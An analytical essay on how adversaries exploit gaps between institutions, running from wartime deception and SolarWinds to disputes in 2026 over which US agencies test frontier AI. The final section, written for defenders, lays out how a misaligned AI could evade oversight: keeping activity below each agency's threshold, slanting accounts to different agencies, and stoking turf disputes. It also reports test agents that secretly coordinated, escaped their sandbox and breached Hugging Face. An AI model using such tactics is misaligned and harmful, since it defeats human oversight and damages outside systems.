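Britain probably does better at giving victims an obvious place to call, though it is a smaller country with fewer regulators. There is little evidence that its victims suffer less harm. Its National Cyber Security Centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, which could reflect more attacks or better reporting. A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would require companies in important sectors to notify their regulator and the center at the same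 time. The United States could adopt a similar rule without merging any agencies if its 27 reporting agencies agreed on a common form.

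## Adversaries who target the gaps between institutions

An adversary targets a gap between institutions when it knows or suspects that the gap exists and chooses its method because of it. Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi benefited from the CIA's failure to tell the FBI about them, but nothing suggests that they had counted on it. They lived openly in San Diego, which they would hardly have done if they had known that the CIA had their names.

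Closing a gap may be enough if an adversary got through it by accident, but one that went looking for a gap will look for another, so the defenders also need to watch where it goes next.

### What would show intent

An attack that succeeds through a gap between institutions is poor evidence that the attacker targeted the gap. Suppose 100 attackers choose their routes without knowing how the defenders are organized, and 10 happen to cross a gap. If the defenders stop 10 percent of attacks at the gap and 90 percent elsewhere, nine attacks succeed through the gap and nine succeed elsewhere. Half of the successful attacks then come through the gap, even though only a tenth of the attackers crossed it and none targeted it.

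The best evidence that an adversary meant to exploit a gap between agencies is its own plans, orders or intercepted messages. The next best is a disadvantageous choice that makes sense only because of the boundary, such as a detour that slows the attack but keeps it out of one agency's area. A change in the adversary's behavior soon after the defenders redraw a boundary is also good evidence. An official's statement that the enemy understands the defenders' laws is weaker, because the official has usually inferred this from the attack itself.

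### Double-Cross and the rival German services

Germany had two competing intelligence services for most of the Second World War. The Abwehr belonged to the armed forces, and the Sicherheitsdienst (SD) belonged to the SS. Each ran its own spies and distrusted the other, so neither was well placed to notice that the other's spies were false.

Many of the Abwehr's spies in Britain were working for the British. By MI5's count, it turned 120 German agents during the war. From January 1941, the Twenty Committee (named for the Roman numeral XX, a double cross) coordinated what they told Germany. "We actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country," its chairman, the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, wrote in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*.

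The rivalry between the Abwehr and the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, probably helped the British a little. An Abwehr officer who admitted that his best agent was a fraud would have damaged his own career and given the SS an argument for taking over his service. But his career would have given him a reason to believe in the agent even without the SD. The British had the advantage mainly because they caught the agents and read the Abwehr's coded messages, which showed whether the Germans believed the agents' reports.

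In February 1944, after an Abwehr officer in Istanbul defected to the British, Hitler ordered the Abwehr placed under SS control. This provides a rough test of whether Double-Cross depended on the division between the two services. If it did, it should have suffered after the order. Instead it had its greatest success that June, when the double agent Juan Pujol told the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion from a bigger attack near Calais. Germany kept strong forces around Calais for weeks, and in July it awarded Pujol the Iron Cross.

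The test is imperfect, because the merger was incomplete in June and many of the same officers were still running the same agents. Even so, it suggests that the British, who knew about the rivalry, profited from it more than they relied on it in their planning. The German reform also addressed a different fault. Hitler wanted a more loyal service, but Germany needed someone without a stake in the agents to check them again.

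### SolarWinds and servers inside the United States

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to network software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. The update left about 18,000 organizations open to attack, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies, among others. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the hackers were widely believed to work for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. They ran part of the operation from servers inside the United States.

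The NSA may collect intelligence only abroad, and the FBI generally needs a court order to monitor a server inside the United States. Hackers who rent an American server therefore move out of view of the NSA, which has great technical reach, and the FBI must find a reason to investigate before it can monitor them.

On March 25, 2021, Senator Jack Reed asked General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command, whether adversaries were exploiting a gap between civilian and military authorities. Nakasone replied that the trouble was no longer a failure to connect the dots, because "we can't see all of the dots", according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on United States Special Operations Command* (2021). He called this a "blind spot" and said that adversaries understood American laws and policies. CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into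 digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* quotes him as saying that they could rent a server, use it and take it down "before a warrant can be issued".

Nakasone may have had secret evidence of what the hackers intended, but he gave none in public. Another good explanation for their use of American servers is that traffic from a nearby address looks ordinary to the victim's security staff. FireEye, the security company that discovered the campaign in its own network, reported that the hackers mostly used internet addresses in the same country as each victim. Hackers hiding from their victims would be expected to do this whatever the rules for the NSA.

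A Russian intelligence service surely knows that the NSA works under legal limits, but it is much less certain that the service rented American servers because of those limits. Suppose that 90 percent of hackers trying to avoid the NSA would use American servers against American victims, and that 60 percent of hackers who had never thought about the NSA would do the same. Finding such servers would multiply the odds of deliberate avoidance by only 1.5, raising an even chance to 60 percent.

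The warrant requirement also seems less of an obstacle because, in an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act immediately and apply to the court within seven days. However, someone must notice the server first, and the sensors CISA already had on federal networks, which needed no warrant, also failed to detect the intrusion.

Civil-liberties advocates reply that the blind spot is deliberate. Congress passed the surveillance act in 1978 after learning that the NSA had collected Americans' telegrams and monitored antwar activists and civil rights leaders. An article on an activist site, *Senators Ready to Give NSA More Domestic Power Over SolarWinds Hack*, accused senators of using the intrusion as an excuse to expand the agency's powers at home. Nakasone did not ask for those powers. He told the senators that his responsibilities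 were "rightly outside of the country", and Nextgov's *No Domestic Surveillance Authorities Needed, NSA Director Reiterates* (2021) reports that he repeated the point three weeks later.

He wanted companies to share more of what they saw. In May 2021, an executive order directed agencies to remove contract terms that kept technology suppliers from reporting intrusions to the government. A January 2021 order had directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to check the identities of foreign customers, though the department did not propose a rule until 2024. Identity checks are a good way to address this kind of gap because they make it harder for foreign spies to rent American servers without letting the NSA watch Americans.

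### China's maritime militia

A Chinese fishing boat that blocks another country's ship could be breaking a navigation rule, committing a crime or taking part in a military operation. Maritime regulators, coast guards and navies handle these cases under different rules. Boats in China's maritime militia can fit any of the three descriptions because their crews are fishermen and other civilian sailors whom the state organizes to support its claims at sea.

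In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the Impeccable, an unarmed US Navy surveillance ship, south of the island of Hainan. One belonged to the Chinese navy, two belonged to civilian maritime agencies, and two were trawlers. The trawlers did the riskiest work, stopping in the Impeccable's path and trying to snag the sonar equipment it was towing. Rahman, reviewing the book *China's Maritime Gray Zone Operations*, writes that China prefers a similar arrangement, in which the militia goes in front, the coast guard supports it from a distance, and the navy usually waits over the horizon.

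The evidence of intent is much better here than for SolarWinds. The Diplomat's *Andrew Erickson and Ryan Martinson on China and the Maritime Gray Zone* (2019) explains that Chinese leaders want to advance their claims without badly harming relations with other states, and that they use the coast guard and militia because warships are more provocative. Militia crews often pretend to be ordinary fishermen.

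The boats' behavior can also reveal their purpose. In March 2021 the Philippines counted about 220 Chinese vessels moored together at Whitsun Reef, inside its exclusive economic zone. China said they were fishing boats sheltering from rough seas, but the Philippines said the weather was good and the boats were not fishing. Crews that go weeks without fishing probably have another source of income.

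Not every Chinese trawler belongs to the militia, though. CIMSEC's *China's Maritime Militia and Fishing Fleets* notes that the state's control over its fishermen is weak and hard for outsiders to measure. Chinese leaders clearly aim to stay below the level that would bring a military response, but there is less evidence for the popular claim that they study how, say, the US Navy and the US Coast Guard divide their work.

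One response is to treat all the boats alike. In 2019 Admiral John Richardson, the head of the US Navy, said he had warned China that the Navy would respond to provocations by the militia and the coast guard as it would to provocations by China's navy. This makes the disguise somewhat less useful, but it also makes a frightened captain more likely to fire on real fishermen. In 2023 the United States and the Philippines made clear that their defense treaty covers an armed attack on either country's coast guard vessels anywhere in the South China Sea, though a blast from a water cannon probably doesn't count as an armed attack.

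Another response is to send more ships that can enforce the law. *The Era of Coast Guards* (Cooper, 2024) proposes a combined force of law enforcement agencies from the United States and its partners in the region. The US Coast Guard may not have the ships for this, since testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) listed its limited capacity for such work as a key vulnerability. Since 2023, the Philippine coast guard has used a cheaper method, regularly publishing video of these encounters. The videos don't make the boats leave, but they make their disguise less useful.

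### Drones over German airports

Drone sightings closed the airports in Copenhagen and Munich for several hours in the autumn of 2025. In Germany, 16 state police forces deal with most threats, the Federal Police protect major airports, and the constitution lets the armed forces help only in limited circumstances. A drone can cross from one force's area into another's in less than a minute.

The old rules were especially awkward for the army. According to the federal government's bill to amend them, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), soldiers helping a state against drones could not use weapons. The defense minister also had to consult the interior minister before sending soldiers to prevent a regional disaster. The bill let the defense ministry decide alone on a state's request for help and delegate that decision to officials. It also allowed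 soldiers to use weapons or other means, such as jamming, to prevent an especially serious accident. Parliament passed the bill on February 26, 2026, and the chamber representing the states approved it in March.

The new law was a few months old when an explosive drone came down at Leipzig/Halle airport on August 4. *Deutschland umgehend besser gegen Drohnen sichern* (von Notz, Mihalic and colleagues, 2026), an opposition motion by Green members of parliament, describes camera footage of the drone striking the wing of a Ukrainian transport plane, near where such planes usually carry fuel. The drone failed to explode. The airport's sensors had not detected it, so nobody had to decide who was allowed to shoot it down.

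The Greens nonetheless argued that the amendment had left responsibilities unsettled, and wanted the Federal Police to take charge nationwide. The Social Democrats, who were in government, replied that the law had strengthened the authorities, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nach Drohne in Leipzig* (2026). Both parties had a point. The amendment gave soldiers real powers, but the police and the army still shared the job, and even some agencies in the new joint drone defense center were skeptical of it, according to the Greens' motion. A single lead agency would help most after someone has spotted a drone, but the Leipzig incident showed a more basic need for better sensors.

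On September 1 the German government blamed Russia for the Leipzig airport drone attack, citing police work, the pattern of the attack and intelligence findings. Investigators had also found DNA on the drone that matched traces from a 2024 arson attack on a DHL plane, which had already been blamed on Russia. Höller (2026) reports in *German government blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack with explosives* that Vladimir Putin accused Germany of falsifying evidence. If the German finding is right, Russia meant to destroy a plane that carried munitions to Ukraine. That doesn't show that Russia was exploiting the division between German police and soldiers, since the plane would have been just as attractive a target if one agency had guarded the whole airport.

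Unarmed flights would be a better way to study that division, because each could show who responds and how quickly. In their motion, the Greens say that Russia is using drones to test Germany's security system, but they offer little evidence. German airports reported 166 flying objects in the first half of 2026, 64 percent more than a year earlier, though some of the increase may come from people looking harder. In its own bill, the government had called it only conceivable that foreign states were behind the flights. *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik* (Stemmler, 2026), an article in a left-wing daily, went further and treated the threat as a story sustained by politicians and the media.

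The change in the law could help settle the matter. If suspicious flights moved from places that soldiers can now defend to places that only a state's police protect, this would suggest that someone was tracking the rules closely. Detecting such a shift would require counts by location, because a national total would not show it.

### Cables in the Baltic

In October 2023 the container ship Newnew Polar Bear dragged its anchor across a gas pipeline and telecommunications cables in the Gulf of Finland, then sailed on to Russia before anyone boarded it. The damage was in exclusive economic zones, where coastal states control resources such as fish and gas but have limited power over foreign ships. The main authority over a ship there is the country whose flag it flies, which may be far away and uninterested.

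Finland responded more quickly on December 25, 2024, when the Cook Islands-flagged tanker Eagle S damaged a cable. Finnish authorities contacted the ship at 3:20 p.m., and the crew falsely told them that both anchors were up and secured. The ship continued for more than three hours and cut four more cables. At the authorities' urging, it then entered Finnish territorial waters, where their powers were much stronger, and the coast guard and armed forces boarded it together.

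The gap between jurisdictions also affected the prosecution of three Eagle S officers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026) explains that Article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reserves criminal cases over an "incident of navigation" for the flag state or the accused sailors' own countries. A Helsinki court dismissed the case on that ground in October 2025. An appeals court reversed most of the decision on August 27, 2026, after the officers had left Finland. *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the appeals court accepted that the anchor might first have dropped by accident, but held that the crew's conduct after the radio call was not accidental.

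This gives coast guards a practical reason to call a suspicious ship early, because a crew that answers honestly will probably stop, and one that lies may lose the protection of Article 97.

On November 5, 2026, a Helsinki court convicted two men from another ship, the Fitburg, which had damaged cables the previous New Year's Eve. Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) reports that the captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months. The court found that they had acted deliberately, noting that the ship had dragged its anchor for about 130 kilometers. According to Perälä's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista* (2026), the court also found that the crew had lowered the anchor in Russian waters.

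The verdict proves less about the Russian government than about the two sailors. Under Finnish law, a person causes damage intentionally by going ahead while regarding it as quite probable, even if damage isn't the goal. In August, before the verdict, officials from several countries around the North and Baltic seas had told Martin's news service that their governments were increasingly confident the cable breaks were accidents that the Kremlin had not directed. The ships' choice of flag is also weak evidence of a plan against cables, because many old tankers carrying Russian oil use the flags of distant countries to get around sanctions and would do so even if the Baltic had no cables. So far, the public evidence fits Russia benefiting from a legal gap better than it fits a deliberate plan to exploit one.

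### What the strategy requires

An adversary who wants to exploit a gap between institutions must first find it. Much of the necessary information is public, in statutes, court rulings and parliamentary debates, so a foreign government or a misaligned AI can easily learn it. Anyone who read the German bill, for example, could learn that soldiers were not yet allowed to shoot at drones. It is harder to learn how agencies behave in practice, such as how long one takes to answer another's call, and an adversary may have to provoke them to find out.

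An adversary who exploits these gaps must keep each action below the level at which any one institution responds. Suppose the police, the coast guard and the navy each act only when they see more than 10 units of harm. An adversary can cause 8 units in each one's area without provoking any of them. The total is 24, more than twice what any of the three would tolerate, but only someone who adds up all three records will see it.

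The strategy is therefore slow. To cause 240 units of harm in steps of 8, the adversary must act 30 times. If each action carries a 3 percent chance of a mistake that exposes the whole campaign, the chance of at least one is about 60 percent. An adversary in a hurry will do better with one large attack, though it will have to accept the response. The slow strategy gives defenders many small chances to catch the adversary, but they can use those chances only if someone has the job of comparing incidents that each agency, from its own records, rightly considered minor.

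## The contest over frontier AI inside the US government in 2026

CAISI tests AI models, the NSA breaks into computers and CISA defends them. Each had a reasonable claim to lead when a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, proved very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials spent the spring of 2026 arguing over who should judge such models before their release. In June President Trump gave the most important decision to the NSA, but he spread the rest of the work so widely that it is still unclear who is in charge.

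This case involved more open turf fighting than most of the earlier ones, but the most visible delay came from people who feared that testing by any government agency would hold American companies back.

### From Mythos to the June order

In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it did not fully release to the public because of its hacking ability. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices. Bessent found an ally in White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who had not usually dealt with AI policy, Axios'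 *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported. The NSA was soon testing Mythos, according to Defense One.

Commerce acted first in public when CAISI announced agreements on May 5 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement agency. A copy of the notice, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, survives, but Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the original was gone from the website by the afternoon of May 11. The Next Web wrote that CAISI's staff were ordered to take it down without explanation. Deleting a notice doesn't cancel an agreement, so the removal is better evidence of a quarrel over who should speak for the government than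 of a halt to testing.

Meanwhile, the Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials were resisting. The Washington Post reporters Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, relied on two anonymous sources for the proposal and quoted one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The phrase soon became the standard description, and The Next Web credited it to "people involved". The agencies did disagree, but the most quoted evidence of how bitter the dispute was comes from one unnamed person.

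On May 21 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier models at the last minute, saying it might reduce America's advantage. Horizon relays reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had stepped in to delay it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2.

If that is right, the argument between Commerce and the intelligence agencies explains little of the twelve-day delay, because the final order would have divided the work in much the same way. The Next Web described a draft that, unlike the signed order, gave CAISI a formal mandate. There may have been several drafts. A summary that Axios saw and reported in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* fits Lennett's account better, since it already had Treasury setting up a center for software flaws with help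 from the NSA and CISA.

### What the official texts assign

The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs Treasury, the NSA and CISA to jointly develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory license.

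The three agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST, and other bodies about the test and the voluntary arrangements. The NSA's director must consult a shorter list of officials about a particular model, and Commerce is not on it. The department therefore has no guaranteed say in how individual models are assessed, although it already had testing agreements with developers.

The White House's companion memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), went to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary. It gives the NSA several more jobs, shared with the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and, in most cases, the Energy Department. These jobs include helping companies protect their models from theft, drawing up standard testing methods for national security systems, writing a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and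 setting up exchanges of AI data and models among agencies.

| Body | June 2 order | NSPM-11 | October task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the test; its director designates covered models | Helps companies secure models; helps write a security strategy and testing methods; helps set up data and model exchanges | Not among the named members, though its parent department is |
| Treasury | Sets up the center for software flaws; helps design the test | Consulted on a security strategy | Its secretary is a member |
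| CISA | Issues directives for civilian networks; helps design the test | No task by name | Not among the named members |
| Commerce | Consulted through NIST | Not mentioned | Not among the named members |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted on most tasks | Reviews the strategy and testing methods | Helps run a working group |
| Director of National Intelligence | No task | Leads on foreign AI; helps write the strategy and testing methods; helps set up the exchanges | Chairs it |

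The texts leave two gaps. First, the threshold for a covered model depends only on hacking skill. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. Horizon notes that some experts expect AI to cause a similar shock in biology, and that CAISI's mandate covers biological as well as cyber risks.

Second, NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover everything from preparation to recovery, but the public text never uses the term again or assigns the job to anyone. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may have assigned it. Even then, most staff at a company with a malfunctioning model could not read the annex to find out whom to call.

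Shared leadership could also use up the time for testing. If Treasury, the NSA and CISA each wanted 12 days alone with a model, they would need 36 days, six more than the 30-day maximum. They could test in parallel, but someone would have to arrange it. Under NSPM-11, agencies are to coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

The two June documents gave Commerce almost no role, but later that month it used export controls to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model, according to Horizon. Commerce already had the legal power to do this without a company's consent, while the NSA's new arrangement depended on companies volunteering.

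### Where the testing should sit

Supporters of civilian testing argue that companies will not volunteer their best models to intelligence agencies. Commerce officials also warned, according to The Next Web, that other countries would regard tests run by such agencies as weaponized. CAISI already had experienced testers and agreements with developers. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly asked the government to keep CAISI in the testing role. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) described CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for AI companies. OpenAI's support is weaker evidence than the letter, since a company may prefer a tester that cannot punish it.

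The first argument for the intelligence agencies is their expertise. The NSA has some of the government's best hackers and knows what foreign hackers are trying to do, so it can judge whether a model would help those hackers. It can also keep the results secret, which matters because a detailed account of what a model can break into would be useful to criminals. One advocate quoted by Defense One said "it would be insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools. That is a good argument for giving the NSA access, but it doesn't follow that the agency should decide which models need special care. The NSA also uses software flaws to spy, so it may sometimes want a flaw that a model has found to go unfixed.

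Developers' trust in the testing agency matters because a voluntary system can catch only the dangerous models they submit. Suppose the NSA would recognize 90 percent of the dangerous models it tested, but developers would submit only 60 percent of them. It would catch 54 percent of all dangerous models. If CAISI recognized only 70 percent but received 90 percent, it would catch 63 percent. If developers submitted that same 90 percent to CAISI and the NSA helped test them, the government could catch up to 81 percent. The NSA's AI Security Center reportedly already works with CAISI on evaluations, so the choice between the agencies is less stark than the dispute made it seem.

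Nobody knows the real submission rates, but the NSA's testing of Anthropic's Mythos shows that at least one leading model reached the agency. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, which had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused the military unrestricted use of its models. NSPM-11 directs the defense secretary to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is to prevent suppliers from disabling systems the military relies on. A developer could reasonably worry that what it told the NSA's testers would reach the officials who decide on its contracts.

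A third view is that no single agency should have the whole job. Treasury knows the banks, CISA works with all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, and the Energy Department's laboratories have classified computers and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Few observers would have predicted Treasury's role six months earlier, according to Horizon, and the next surprise could bring in the health agencies. This argument is persuasive as a case for using every agency's expertise, but weaker as a case for sharing decisions among them, because an agency can contribute what it knows about a model without helping decide what to do about it.

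### The October task force

In July the administration launched Treasury's center for software flaws under the name GOLD EAGLE. On September 29 it announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

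On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other officials alongside him: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. Its members also include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

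Clayton seemed an odd choice. His office had no task in the June 2 order and had just been through deep staff cuts. DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that he would also lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which intelligence chiefs normally stay out of. But he had no testing program of his own to protect, and he could ask the NSA and the Treasury for help without competing for their new tasks.

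The task force has 120 days to work out what the government should be responsible for. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates the start of that period to October 15, when the group adopted its charter, so it should end on February 12, 2027. The members also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, a broader scope than that of the June order. Sacks co-chairs the council, and its members include Jensen Huang, the head of the AI chipmaker Nvidia. They know the technology well, but some of them have a great deal of money at stake in what the report concludes.

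*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Filling in a visa form takes no hacking skill, so a test of hacking skill would poorly predict which models might do it.

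The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But the White House said no new laws or rules were discussed at the October 15 meeting, so any punishment would have to come from existing powers. The most obvious is Ferguson's, since his commission can sue companies that deceive consumers.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, were to run the working group on the industry accord together. Clayton now holds both their jobs, so the group no longer has a second leader to offer another view.

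### What the dispute cost

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the new order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some secrecy makes sense for a report that explains how a model breaks into computers, but less so for CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which the Senate letter praised and which companies can use when choosing what to buy.

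Critics also allege that officials kept CAISI out of interagency meetings. If so, the exclusion probably did more damage than the pause, because the people who had tested the most models were not there to correct mistaken claims about a model.

The evidence of harm is stronger for CISA. It was short of staff and did not get the early access to Mythos that other agencies had, Axios reported. One industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game". By June 11, nine days after Trump had told CISA to help design the test of hacking skill, the White House was still considering whether to let it use Mythos to scan federal networks (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). Without access, CISA's staff would probably find it hard to design a good test for this kind of model.

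Competition over turf does not seem to be the main reason for this. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its first director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election, which Trump lost. A clearer division of duties would not fix a president's grudge against an agency. The Brennan Center similarly blamed the administration's openness to outside interests and its contradictory impulses about regulating AI. The better evidence of personal rivalry is Axios's report of a clash between Cairncross and Bessent, who both favored action.

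CISA's absence from the task force drew criticism within a day. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency was "nowhere to be seen". A month later, experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force*, thought the group could have trouble working with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA was missing from public accounts of the task force, but its staff may have been helping in private.

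On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage those companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA already collects such reports, but *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the information-sharing law was about to expire. If companies' lawyers told them to stop reporting when it did, a new reporting channel would be of little use.

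The administration's best reply is that CISA and the other agencies are working together. The White House (2026) said in its July announcement of GOLD EAGLE that Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon had "worked closely" with industry, and that the center had already begun to receive reports of software flaws and rank them by urgency. It did not say how many flaws anyone had fixed, so the claim is hard to judge. CISA's acting director had also told staff that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people.

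In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA issued joint guidance on incidents involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Because the three agencies had to agree on a text, the guidance is better evidence of cooperation than a press release would be. It suggests that their specialists could work together while their superiors were still arguing over authority. But guidance cannot give any of the agencies the power to direct the others or to order a company to shut down a model.

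### A regulator in Commerce

Some members of Congress want to give the Commerce Department, which lost the most in June, the power to block dangerous AI models. By early December they had put forward three major proposals, each of which would create an AI regulator inside Commerce with that power, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Trump specifically declined to do in his June order. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

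A regulator that could legally compel companies to cooperate would weaken the argument that only a trusted civilian agency can persuade them to. It would still need the NSA's help to judge how well AI models can hack. It would also need staff, and a department that had just been told to stop publishing its findings might struggle to recruit them.

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, so even if Trump signed it in January, the arrangements of June 2026 would have to last until the middle of 2028.

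## How a misaligned AI could exploit divided institutions

The U.S. government has not settled how its agencies divide responsibility for frontier AI, which would matter most if a model itself became the threat. A misaligned AI trying to avoid shutdown could exploit the same gaps between institutions that human adversaries exploit, using hundreds of copies of itself.

The best-documented incident so far falls well short of this. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The two companies did not realize they were investigating the same event until a week after the break-in ended. The slow response helped the models, but they were trying to cheat on a test, and investigators have not reported that the models counted on the delay.

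### Four ways to use a gap

An AI could spread its activity so thinly that each institution sees too little to act on. Suppose nine agencies each record an average of 100 odd events a week, with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI adds 10 events to each agency's total. An agency would see a rise that large by chance about one week in six, so none would investigate. If the nine pooled their records, they would normally count 900 events a week, with a standard deviation of only 30 because random ups and downs partly cancel out. The AI's 90 extra events would stand out, since a rise that large would happen by chance only about once in 740 weeks.

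To do this, the AI would need a foothold in many places, a way for its copies to coordinate, and a fair idea of what each agency ignores. Anyone who added up the nine counts could defeat this strategy, as long as the agencies counted the same kinds of event and the odd events each one normally sees were unrelated to those at the others.

An AI could also act where nobody clearly has the power to stop it, as in the earlier example of a model on rented machines overseas. The AI would need money or stolen accounts, and enough legal knowledge to identify such places. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use a similar case to ask who would detect the model, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. A government could prepare by letting one body order a temporary shutdown immediately and settling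 jurisdiction afterwards. It would still need agreements with other countries to shut down machines abroad.

A misaligned AI could also give agencies different accounts of the same event. It might leave evidence of a Chinese attack for one agency and of a criminal gang's involvement for another. If several agencies used it as an analyst, it could slant each summary differently. This would work only if each agency trusted the channel it relied on and the agencies did not compare what they had received. Agencies can defend against this by comparing the original records and keeping them where the AI cannot alter them.

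A misaligned AI might find it easiest to encourage an existing turf dispute, because it would not have to invent anything. A true but badly timed leak about one agency's plans could make another stop cooperating. The AI would need to know who was quarreling with whom, which newspapers often report, and it would need a way to reach officials without revealing itself. Its involvement would be very hard to detect, since officials who already distrusted one another would have little reason to look for an outside cause. A superior who settles disputes quickly would give the AI fewer opportunities than one who lets them run for months, as the White House did in the spring of 2026.

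### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's models attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. Each copy of a model worked as an agent in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

People inside OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving one another notes in a shared software store in May. Around May 26, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator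 control of it. They rebuilt the store, and testing resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

This was stovepiping in the sense that information stayed in one part of an organization, in this case a single company. No rival agency or secrecy law caused it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings.

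The agents got back onto the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and 13 they used leaked credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. The company said it did not know which model was involved and had told law enforcement. Many of the experts Bailey spoke to for *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (2026) assumed that a foreign government was probing defenses.

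OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Four people, including a Hugging Face co-founder, told Reuters the companies did not communicate until July 20, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

The two companies agree on what happened next. On July 19, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to files that its agents had stored on an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted the company on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they found the connection within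 a day of comparing it. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

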